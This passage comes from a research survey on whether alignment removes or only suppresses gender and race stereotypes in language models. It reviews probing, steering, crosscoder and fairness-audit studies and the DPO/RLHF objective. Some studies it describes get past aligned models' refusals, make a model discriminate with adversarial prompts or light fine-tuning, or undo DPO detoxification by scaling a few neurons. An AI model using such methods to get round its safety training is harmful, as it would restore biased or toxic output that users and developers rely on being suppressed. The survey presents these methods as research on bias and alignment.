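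Fine-tuning had mixed results on two tasks that were more realistic. When Llama wrote short reading texts for people learning English, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. When it wrote bedtime stories about the same professions, fine-tuning didn't reduce the bias. One of the fine-tuned model's stories is about "a kind and compassionate nurse named Emma". Neutral wording may be harder to use in stories because they need a main character, and it is awkward to write about one without giving them a gender.

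The stories are better evidence of a surviving stereotype than the 1950s prompt, because nobody asked for gender roles in them. A model that no longer treated nurses as women by default could still follow the 1950s instruction from historical information that most nurses at the time were women. A fairer test would have the model choose "he" or "she" with no instruction about gender roles.

The ablation results have a similar weakness. The gender direction comes from pairs such as "she" and "he", so removing it probably makes it hard for the model to express any gender, whatever the reason. Neutral text counts as unbiased, so polarisation should fall even if the link between nurses and women is elsewhere in the activations, or if the genders came from the 1950s instruction.

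One could check this with sentences that state the gender, such as "My sister is an electrician". If the ablated model no longer continues with "she", the ablation has removed more than a stereotype. Ablating random directions would also help, but the paper uses them only as a baseline for the encoded scores. The experiment shows that gendered output depends on this direction, but it doesn't show where the stereotype comes from.

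The original Llama was already instruction-tuned but still had a polarisation of 0.44 on neutral sentences, so its ordinary alignment had left plenty of this bias in the output. To learn how ordinary alignment affects the activations, researchers have to compare aligned models with their base models.

### Base models and their aligned versions

Many probing studies examine only finished models. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with 71.7% accuracy at the best layer. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) studied gender in first names in four models from four developers. Such studies can show that information is readable in a model, but without the matching base model they can't show whether alignment strengthened it, weakened it or left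 it unchanged.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, took probes trained on base models and applied them unchanged to the aligned versions. They did this for Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and 01.AI's Yi-6B. The questions asked for numbers that aligned models often refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. Other questions covered countries, political figures and made-up names.

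The method has four steps:

1. Run the base model on a harmless sentence, "This document describes" followed by, say, an occupation, and save the last token's activation.
2. Ask the base model the question directly and record its number.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the number from the activation.
4. Apply the regression to the aligned model's activations, and compare its predictions with the numbers the aligned model gives once the researchers have got past its refusals.

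On many questions, a probe trained on the base model predicted the aligned model's answers about as well as one trained on the aligned model. For occupations, the base model's probe worked best on IQ and the percentage of women. It did much worse on political figures and made-up names, although probes trained on the aligned models often did poorly on those too.

When a probe transfers like this, alignment has probably left the information along much the same direction. But the percentage of women in an occupation is a fact about the labour market, and even an unprejudiced model should encode it at least roughly. Estimates of the IQ of cleaners or lawyers are closer to a stereotype.

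Shrivastava and Holtzman also measured success with a correlation, which wouldn't fall if alignment had weakened every association by the same factor. They reported the best layer for each question, which tends to make the result look stronger. They conclude that instruction tuning merely suppresses the direct expression of harmful information, but their data support only the narrower claim that the pattern of some associations survives in a readable form, at unknown strength.

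Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, and both with BERT. They measured bias in each model's embeddings and output for seven categories of stereotypes about women. To produce the output, BERT filled in hidden words and the Llama models continued stories.

Embeddings and output agreed best in the chat model, with a correlation of 0.55 (*p* = 0.0008). The correlation was 0.39 in BERT (*p* = 0.054), and the base Llama showed an "intermediate but inconsistent" pattern. If alignment simply suppressed the model's associations in its output, the agreement should have been weaker in the chat model.

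The difference is weak evidence, though. The *p*-values imply about 34 data points for the chat model and 25 for BERT, too few to establish that 0.55 and 0.39 differ. Base models also tend to drift off topic when they continue a prompt, and noisier output would lower the correlation even if both Llama models encoded the same stereotypes. The chat model was also writing stories, the kind of task in which Bouchouchi and colleagues found that fine-tuning failed to restrain the bias.

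A model that reads images allows a clearer comparison before and after alignment. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of workers whose gender was not visible, and measured whether its activations were closer to words for women or words for men. In the middle layers of both the base and instruction-tuned versions, nurses and florists leaned female, while firefighters and construction workers leaned male. The female signal weakened towards the last layers in both versions, but more so after instruction tuning.

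Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer that pretraining created this asymmetry and alignment amplified it. That is hard to reconcile with their broader remark that alignment masks the representations without modifying them. Alignment seems to have left the middle layers mostly unchanged and altered the late ones, roughly as expected if it acts on how the association affects the output.

### New representations in aligned models

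Alignment can also add information about stereotypes. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) computes separate "bias vectors" for gender, race and religion in Llama 2 7B and its chat version. Each vector is the average difference between the activations for a stereotyped answer and for one that goes against the stereotype.

In the chat model, the gender and race vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the base model, the similarity was much lower and tended to fall in later layers. The pairs involving religion showed the same contrast. Lu and Rimsky suggest that RLHF leads the model to lump different biases together as topics it should refuse.

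If so, the chat model may have learned a general feature for objectionable answers, which would appear in all three vectors. The older associations could still be present, because a vector built from whole answers mixes the stereotype with the model's evaluation of it. However, the examples were multiple-choice questions, which a base model may handle less reliably. That could make its vectors noisier, and noisy vectors tend to look less similar.

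Researchers can look for new features directly with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the base model, the feature probably exists only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that a common way of training crosscoders mislabels many shared features as new, and that a different sparsity rule largely avoids this error.

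One of the chat-only features found in Gemma 2 2B with the better rule responded strongly to "I really don't like french people!" and not at all to a question about building a bomb. The paper labels it a detector of stereotype-based unethical content. The example expresses dislike but contains no stereotype, so the label needs more testing. Still, the feature does suggest that alignment taught the model to recognise some kinds of prejudice. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies, so a study that uses only plain text could miss them.

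None of this shows that the link between nurses and women changed. Sun and colleagues found that an aligned Llama 3 represents race less in ambiguous prompts, which is more direct evidence that alignment can change what a model represents about a group.

### Can training reduce what a model encodes?

Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in encoder models such as BERT, which turn text into vectors for other software to use. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used a dataset of 396,347 biographies to test how easily a probe could read a person's gender from their biography before and after several debiasing methods.

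They measured readability as compression. Sending someone the gender label of each person in the dataset takes one bit per label if the two labels are equally likely. If the receiver also has the model's activations and a probe trained on the labels sent so far, each label that the probe predicts confidently takes much less than one bit. Compression is the number of bits needed without the probe divided by the number needed with it (the paper prints the ratio inverted, but its values only make sense this way). Unlike accuracy, compression is higher when a probe can learn the information from few examples.

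In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08, so 10,000 labels would take about 433 bits to encode instead of 10,000. The most effective method, counterfactual data augmentation, replaces gendered words in the training text. In a BERT-large trained this way from the start, compression fell to 11.98, and the same labels would take about 835 bits. Applying the method after ordinary pretraining only reduced compression to 20.34.

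Another method, dropout, switches off random parts of the network during training. Applying it to BERT-base after pretraining improved the model's scores on all three bias benchmarks, but gender became slightly easier to read from its internal representations, with compression rising from 23.47 to 24.63.

Fine-tuning the models to predict people's occupations had a much larger effect. It sharply reduced the readable gender information, often to below the level in a network that started from random weights. So later training can remove a lot of information from a model's final layers, even when it isn't meant to debias the model. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning favors features that help with the new task. They also warn that the remaining bias may lie in the classifier added on top.

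Two differences limit how far this result applies to chatbots. The probe detects a person's actual gender, which is demographic information, so its success is not evidence of a stereotype, although the paper calls it bias. Also, an occupation classifier can work without gender information, but a chatbot needs it to write "her" after "my sister", so there is less reason for alignment to remove it.

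### How little isolates preference training

| Study | Models compared | Training between them | What the study measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchouchi and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Gemma chat models, before and after fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning against bias | Gender leaning of professions and sports | Smaller, but above the random baseline in Llama |
| Shrivastava and Holtzman | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Yi-6B, base and aligned | Whole alignment process | Answers about occupations, countries and people | Base probes transfer on some questions |
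| Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem | Llama 2 7B, base and chat | Whole alignment process | Match between embeddings and output | Clearer match in the chat model |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B, base and instruct | Whole alignment process | Gender leaning of pictured workers | Similar pattern, with a stronger late loss of the female signal |
| Lu and Rimsky | Llama 2 7B, base and chat | Whole alignment process | Similarity of gender and race bias vectors | Much higher in the chat model |
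| *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | Whole alignment process | Features in a middle layer | New feature for prejudiced content |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | BERT-large, ordinary and debiased | Debiasing during pretraining | Gender of people in biographies | Compression falls from 23.08 to 11.98 |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference training. Bouchouchi and colleagues didn't use it, and the comparisons of base and aligned models measure the combined effect of every alignment stage.

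The studies that do separate the stages measure only output, and their results differ. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning and found fewer harmful gender stereotypes afterwards, although other safety measures may have contributed. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), models' score for agreeing with stereotyped statements rose from below 0.4 to above 0.8 after alignment. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, perhaps because general training in helpfulness taught the models to agree with users. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), additional RLHF had no clear effect on how closely a large model's choice of pronouns followed real employment statistics.

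Supervised and preference training could therefore push an association in opposite directions, and comparing the base model with the finished one would show only the net effect. The training data also matter. *GenderAlign* audited 3,154 samples from an existing preference dataset that were meant to reduce gender bias, and found that 293 of the preferred answers were themselves biased.

Suitable models for a cleaner test already exist. *How far can bias go?* (2024) compared the output of OLMo 7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preference data. In that data, the preferred answers were less skewed by gender than the rejected ones (an average imbalance of 12.8% against 20.4%). Running the same gender probe on the last two versions would show how preference training affected the encoded stereotype.

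## Do the retained representations affect what aligned models decide?

A probe can find someone's race or gender in an aligned model's activations even if the model doesn't use it when making decisions about them. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and checking whether its decisions change.

The interpretation of these results depends on the size of the intervention. If a decision flips only when researchers amplify the difference between two names to 40 times its normal size, the representation can affect decisions when amplified. If removing the representation closes a gap between two groups, it was affecting decisions in normal use. The suppression account predicts at least the first result. The second matters more to someone deciding whether to use a model for hiring or lending.

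### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for racial information that a model encodes but doesn't act on when it assesses mortgage applications. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name from a list of 15 typically Black names and the other had a name from a list of 15 typically White names.

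Their main model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer instruction-tuned model from Google whose training also covered safety policies on bias and stereotyping. The researchers prompted it to act as a mortgage underwriter and answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and they blocked every other token.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It gave different answers in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, approving only the White applicant in 12 and only the Black applicant in 10 (*p* = 0.83). These counts are hard to reconcile with a true gap of more than about 0.8 percentage points. The model approved applicants with higher credit scores more often, so it did use relevant information.

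At each layer, the researchers computed a race vector, the average last-token activation for Black names minus the average for White names. They didn't scale it to a length of 1, so its length shows how far apart the two averages are. That length grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the penultimate layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

Next, the researchers steered Gemma by adding multiples of the race vector. Before steering, Gemma had approved 32 of the applicants with White names in a sample of 100 pairs. Adding 40 times the vector in the middle layers (18 to 24) turned almost all 32 approvals into denials. Adding it in early or late layers had little effect.

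This was puzzling because the race vector is longest in the late layers. To test whether the late growth was only noise, the researchers added the vector from layer 46 at layer 24. It flipped all 32 approvals at 10 times its length, a lower multiple than layer 24's own vector had needed. They also built placebo vectors from pairs of names of the same race. These were much shorter than the race vector and flipped far fewer decisions.

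Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma amplifies information about race from layer to layer, learns not to use it in its decisions, and flattens it in the last layer as a "fail-safe". On their reading, the model is fair because it suppresses the information, but an attacker could still exploit it because it remains in the model.

### Was the information suppressed?

The experiment shows that Gemma's activations distinguish the two sets of names. The claim that Gemma suppresses the effect of race is stronger, because it requires that race would affect the decision if something in the model didn't prevent it.

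The growth of the race vector is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Activations usually get longer from layer to layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream, and the difference between two activations can grow along with them. The race vector was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46. So relative to the activations, the difference between the two groups seems to have grown very little between those layers.

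The sudden drop in the last layer may have a simple cause too. Models like Gemma rescale the activation after their last layer, and the Hugging Face software the researchers used normally returns the final activation after this rescaling, which shrinks all of it. If the last layer had removed race in particular, the two activations in each pair should have become more similar in direction. Their cosine similarity was close to 1 throughout but dipped in the last layer.

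The paper compares vectors of different lengths and doesn't describe rescaling them to match. The layer 46 vector is much longer than the layer 24 vector, so adding ten times the vector makes a much bigger change at layer 46. That alone could explain why the layer 46 vector flipped decisions at a lower multiple. The placebo vectors are short because differences between names of the same race mostly cancel out when averaged, so even multiplying them by 40 gives a fairly weak intervention. Placebos scaled to the length of the race vector would make a fairer test.

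Steering might also have changed the model's preference for a letter. Approval was always "A" and denial always "B", so strong steering could make the model more likely to choose "B" whatever it stands for. The researchers suspect a letter preference in the base version of Gemma, which approved every applicant. They attribute this to "A" being a more frequent token than "B" in its training text. Swapping the letters and steering again would show whether steering changed the letter preference, but the paper doesn't describe such a test.

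The researchers steered Gemma on four groups of applicants, and the results differed by group. If Gemma links Black names with denial, steering it towards Black names should cause denials and steering it towards White names should cause approvals.

| Applicants | Direction of steering | Possible flip | Flips expected from the stereotype | Flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Towards Black names | To denial | Many | Almost all |
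| Black names, denied | Towards White names | To approval | Many | Few |
| Black names, approved | Towards White names | To denial | Few | Few |
| White names, denied | Towards Black names | To approval | Few | Few |

Tripathy and Buckmann treat this one-sided pattern as a sign of directional bias. However, if the stereotype explained the pattern, steering should also have flipped decisions for the denied applicants with Black names, and it flipped few. Perhaps these applicants were too far from approval for steering to change the decision, since Gemma turned down 69 of the 100 and many of those 69 probably had poor credit scores. Or perhaps steering strongly along this vector makes the model answer "B" for reasons that have little to do with race.

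Results from another model make the stereotype explanation less likely. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, from Alibaba, also approved the two groups at similar rates, but steering worked best on approved applicants with Black names, where a push towards *White* names caused denials. If both models had absorbed the same stereotype about race and creditworthiness from human writing, that push should shift decisions in the same direction in both.

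Steering did not reliably flip the answers of a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on "A" and "B" combined, which suggests that steering had disrupted its ability to follow the instructions.

The strength of the steering limits what we can conclude from the result about ordinary use. Adding the race vector once to the activation for a White name would, on average, turn it into the activation for the matching Black name. The researchers added 5 times the vector at their weakest setting and 40 times at their strongest. At layer 24, the vector is about 1% of the activation's size, so the strongest setting made a change of about 40%, which is larger than any applicant's name would cause. Without steering, changing the name moved the approval rate by 0.13 percentage points across the 1,500 pairs.

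In the formula output bias ≈ *g* × *k*, the gap *g* between the groups is real, but its effect *k* on mortgage decisions is close to zero at normal strength. Alignment may have lowered *k*, which is the suppression account. But *k* may also have been low before alignment, because a model can learn that a name is typically Black without learning to use that in a mortgage decision.

The base model approved everyone regardless of credit score, so there is no earlier pattern of discrimination to compare with. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from properties the base model already had, so the study can't attribute the pattern to alignment.

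They also used sparse autoencoders at four layers to look for individual features that track race. The features that differed most between paired applications had no apparent connection to race. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. They also report that adversarial prompts and light fine-tuning can make Gemma discriminate by name, but such attacks can create a bias as well as reveal one.

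### Steering within a realistic range

One way to avoid extreme steering is to tie its strength to values the model itself produces. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, did this for gender and race in four kinds of decision.

To build a gender vector, the researchers ran each model on sentences that describe people in stereotypically female or male ways. They used the model's own output probabilities to score each sentence from masculine to feminine. They then scaled the vector so that a steering coefficient λ of −1 corresponds to the masculine end of the model's range and 1 to the feminine end.

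They then took descriptions of applicants with no stated gender, removed each one's existing component along the vector, and steered from that neutral point in steps of 0.2. The slope of a straight line fitted to the results measures how much the decision changes per unit of λ.

In one task, the models rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. When the researchers wrote "female" or "male" in the profile, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a "bad" rating was 0.69 percentage points lower for women. Steering gave a slope of −5.11 points, which suggests that the model's ratings depend on gender much more than the written labels showed.

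The researchers then tested whether ordinary text could produce a similar gap. They left gender out of the profiles and gave applicants first names from US birth records. The gap was −4.26 points with names used almost exclusively by women or by men, and between −1.26 and −0.54 when they also included names less exclusive to one gender. The bias found through steering therefore also appears in normal use, though the simpler test had mostly missed it.

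The effects of steering and names match less closely than those two numbers do. The slope is the change per unit of λ, and the masculine and feminine ends are two units apart. Steering from one end to the other would therefore change the probability by about 10 points, more than twice the gap that the most gendered names produced.

Results for the other models were mixed:

| Model | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names | Steering slope |
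|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

Negative numbers mean that the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks. Steering Qwen revealed nothing that the simple test had missed. For Fin-Llama3, a finance model, stated gender had an effect in the opposite direction from both names and steering.

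The results for race are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues adapted the trial experiment from Hofmann and colleagues, in which a defendant's speech is the only evidence. Steering towards "Black" raised conviction rates in all four models they tested. But in Llama, Ministral and Qwen, texts in African American English led to conviction rates 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points lower than equivalent texts in mainstream English. Describing the speaker as Black rather than White lowered conviction rates by 6 to 14 points.

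Perhaps these models limit the influence of race when a prompt makes it visible, and steering bypasses that limit, which would fit the suppression account. However, the researchers built the race vector from texts in the two dialects, so it may also reflect other differences, such as formality. In Saul-7B, a legal model, the dialect vector gave a slope of 19.66 points, compared with 4.62 for a vector built from texts about racial identity. The two vectors came from different layers, which may explain some of the difference.

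Steering seems fairly specific in the credit task. Cyberey and colleagues measured the share of variation in the ratings that came from each of the other facts about the applicants, such as their credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering also doesn't reveal bias in every task. In tests of university admissions and medical diagnosis, most models showed gaps of less than 1 percentage point, whether the researchers changed the text or the activations.

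### Does the model see some users as less competent?

Researchers can also pick a representation that affects decisions and measure how much an ordinary mention of someone's gender or race shifts it. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this with perceived expertise in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*

The expertise vector is the mean difference between a model's representations of sentences by an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). Steering towards expertise made models answer in more complex language. In a hiring task, Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6% of candidates without steering, 74.6% when steered towards expertise and 24.8% when steered away from it.

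In the main experiment, the researchers asked three instruction-tuned models 100 work-related questions for each of 20 professions, adding a phrase such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They projected the prompt's last activation onto the expertise vector to get an expertise score. They measured the output by the answer's reading level, which they computed from sentence length and word difficulty.

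The expertise scores varied between groups more than the reading levels did. Gender and race had little effect on reading level, although users who said they had a high income tended to get more complex answers than those with a low income.

The internal differences varied by model rather than following one familiar stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, and much lower ones to White men. Adding a relevant occupation usually narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

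Fuentes and Mueller argue that output tests underestimate the bias in these models. But some of the contrast between the activations and the answers may come from how each was measured. The expertise score is calculated exactly from the prompt, while the reading level comes from randomly sampled answers of at most 100 tokens, so a small effect is easier to detect in the activations. Reading level also misses other kinds of bias that an answer could show, such as a condescending tone.

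The researchers steered the model by 5 or 10 times the difference between expert and novice sentences. This shows that expertise can affect the output, but not that the small demographic differences do. A better test would be to steer the model by exactly the gap between, say, men and women, and measure how much the answers change.

Their hiring task comes closer to a real decision. It used 111 résumés for an IT job, with names that signalled race and gender. The researchers found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups. Gemma-2-9B's acceptance rates, for example, ranged from 76.6% to 80.2% across groups. The main text says the internal signals still differed between groups, but an appendix reports no significant differences in the expertise scores either. The evidence for a hidden bias on this task is therefore weak.

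The study also compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which bears more directly on alignment. Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the order of the groups mostly unchanged, as the suppression account predicts. It also introduced the gap in reading level between high-income and low-income users, so there the extra training seems to have made the models express a difference that the base models did not.

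### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with decisions that were already biased and tested whether removing information about race and gender would eliminate the bias.

Researchers gave models résumés with names that signalled different races and genders, along with instructions not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, four open models invited Black and White candidates to interview at nearly the same rate, with gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

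Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Their reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal.

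Whenever the realistic details produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

For the open models, the researchers computed race and gender directions from a separate set of synthetic decision prompts. Ablating these directions left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so at every layer and token, the researchers set the projection to the midpoint between the two groups' averages instead of to zero. For example, if Black candidates averaged 5 along the race direction and White candidates averaged 3, they would set every activation to 4 along that direction. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5.

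The correction also worked when race was only implied. In one test, the researchers replaced the names with a college affiliation. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Correcting along the same race and gender directions reduced this gap, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find those directions. Names and colleges therefore seem to feed into a shared representation that affects the decision.

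Earlier work had shown that interventions could change biased answers, but their side effects were less clear. Karvonen and Marks trace these interventions partly to Zou and colleagues, whose 2023 work on "representation engineering" steered models towards fairer answers about ambiguous pronouns. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also raised its age bias score by 13%.

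Two other features, related to neutrality and to considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a question-answering test. Strong steering with any of the 29 features damaged the model's general knowledge. Anthropic warned that the texts that activate a feature don't always predict its effects. Its experiments show that turning the features up or down can influence biased answers, but not that the features cause the bias in normal use.

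The correction for hiring seems to have had milder side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B, the worst affected model. In settings with no bias to correct, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

Of these four studies, this one gives the strongest evidence that aligned models use demographic information at its normal strength. It's much weaker evidence for a suppressed stereotype, because a model that can't tell two groups apart can't treat them differently, whatever its reason for doing so before. The bias also favored Black and female applicants, the reverse of the discrimination they have traditionally faced.

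Alignment or the instructions not to discriminate may have led the models to favour these groups. Meta's statements about diversity don't seem to be the cause, because the bias in the commercial models was about as large after the researchers deleted those statements. The study didn't include base models in the comparison, so its results can't show where the bias came from.

One of the four open models was Gemma-3 12B, which Tripathy and Buckmann also studied. In their mortgage task, a large push towards Black names made the model deny applicants. In the realistic hiring task, it favoured candidates with Black names without any push. The results don't contradict each other, because lending and hiring are different decisions, but someone who used the amplified mortgage result to predict how Gemma would treat Black job applicants would have got the direction wrong.

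## Why might preference training leave associations in place?

In preference training, raters judge a model's answers, not the activations behind them. Training can therefore stop the model from expressing a stereotype on prompts where raters object, without removing the stereotype from the model. The model can even keep expressing it on other prompts if raters see nothing wrong with the answers.

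### What preference training optimises

Training starts from a reference model π_ref, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) gives a score to each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and in RLHF developers fit this reward to people's choices between answers. The goal is a model π that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the reference model. It is 0 when every answer has the same probability under both models, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty. The reward is accurate only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and without a penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

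The best possible model has an exact formula:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, and *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model continues a sentence about a nurse with a stereotype 80% of the time and with something neutral the other 20%. Let β = 1, and let the reward be 3 for the neutral continuation and 0 for the stereotype. The stereotype's weight stays at 0.8, while the neutral continuation's weight rises to 0.2 × *e*³ ≈ 4.02. The stereotype's new probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.02), or about 0.17.

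It doesn't fall to 0 because the last part of the reduction would cost more than it earns:

| Probability of the stereotype | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (reference model) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.17 (optimum) | 2.50 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

On another prompt, the two continuations might earn the same reward. Both weights then grow by the same factor, and the stereotype stays at 0.8. For any two answers to one prompt, the formula gives

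π\*(*y*₁|*x*) / π\*(*y*₂|*x*) = π_ref(*y*₁|*x*) / π_ref(*y*₂|*x*) × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β)

If two responses earn equal rewards, the optimal model chooses between them with the same odds as the reference model. This could explain why GPT-4 disagrees that women are bad managers but still tends to send Julia to the weddings workshop. Raters would reject the statement about women but have little reason to prefer either assignment of workshops. If the reference model chose the stereotyped assignment four times as often as the other, the optimal model would too.

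### Learning from pairs of answers

DPO aims at the same optimum but skips the separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l. The loss for one example is

−log σ(β log[π(*y*_w|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_w|*x*)] − β log[π(*y*_l|*x*) / π_ref(*y*_l|*x*)])

where σ is the same function as in a linear probe. Each of the two terms inside it is an answer's implicit reward, which measures how far training has raised or lowered that answer's probability.

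The loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward). A gap of 3 means that raters choose the neutral continuation about 95% of the time. Before training, π equals π_ref and both implicit rewards are 0. DPO then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one until the gap between their implicit rewards matches the raters' choices. The gap reaches 3 when the stereotype's probability has fallen to about 0.17, where the implicit rewards are 1.43 for the neutral continuation and −1.57 for the stereotype. If raters had split evenly, the loss would be lowest with no gap, and the stereotype's probability would stay at 0.8.

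Real training won't follow the formula exactly, because the formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. What the network learns from objections to one stereotyped statement may therefore affect its responses to other prompts, to an extent that has to be measured.

### Why the objective doesn't require removal

The RLHF and DPO objectives depend on the probabilities a model gives to answers, not directly on its activations. If two networks gave the same probability to every answer, they would have the same loss, even if one linked nurses with women internally and the other didn't. In the approximation output bias ≈ *g* × *k*, training could reduce either the encoded gap *g* or its effect *k* on the output, but the objective doesn't require it to remove the gap.

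Rafailov and colleagues describe a purpose for preference training that is compatible with leaving associations in place. They write that a developer might want a model to be *aware* of a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

The KL penalty may even favour suppression over removal. The link between nurses and women probably helps the reference model predict text on many prompts where nobody objects to the result. Deleting the link would change the answers to those prompts too, which would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The model would incur a smaller penalty by changing only the answers that raters dislike, for example by learning to refuse. This argument is weaker for DPO, which computes its loss only on the pairs in its dataset, so changes to other answers don't directly increase the loss.

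### How DPO reduces toxic language

Researchers have compared networks' internals before and after preference training most thoroughly for toxicity, meaning insults, obscenities and similar language.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer includes a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The key vector determines how active the neuron is for a given residual stream, and the neuron adds its value vector to the stream in proportion to that activity.

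The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Several of these vectors made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream reduced the toxicity score of GPT-2's output from 0.453 to 0.305.

Lee and colleagues then applied DPO, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. All the parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions. The toxic neurons became less active because tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the residual stream, which then matched the toxic neurons' keys less well.

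To reverse the training, the researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by 10. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its original level, while the model's ability to predict ordinary text barely changed. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

The suppression account predicts this result, though a tenfold increase might also have created some new toxicity. Making the same change to the original GPT-2 would help separate the two effects.

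Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They tested GPT-2 medium and three larger base models. In each one, they set the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this should have lowered toxicity almost as much as DPO did. In Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the adjustment achieved between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction.

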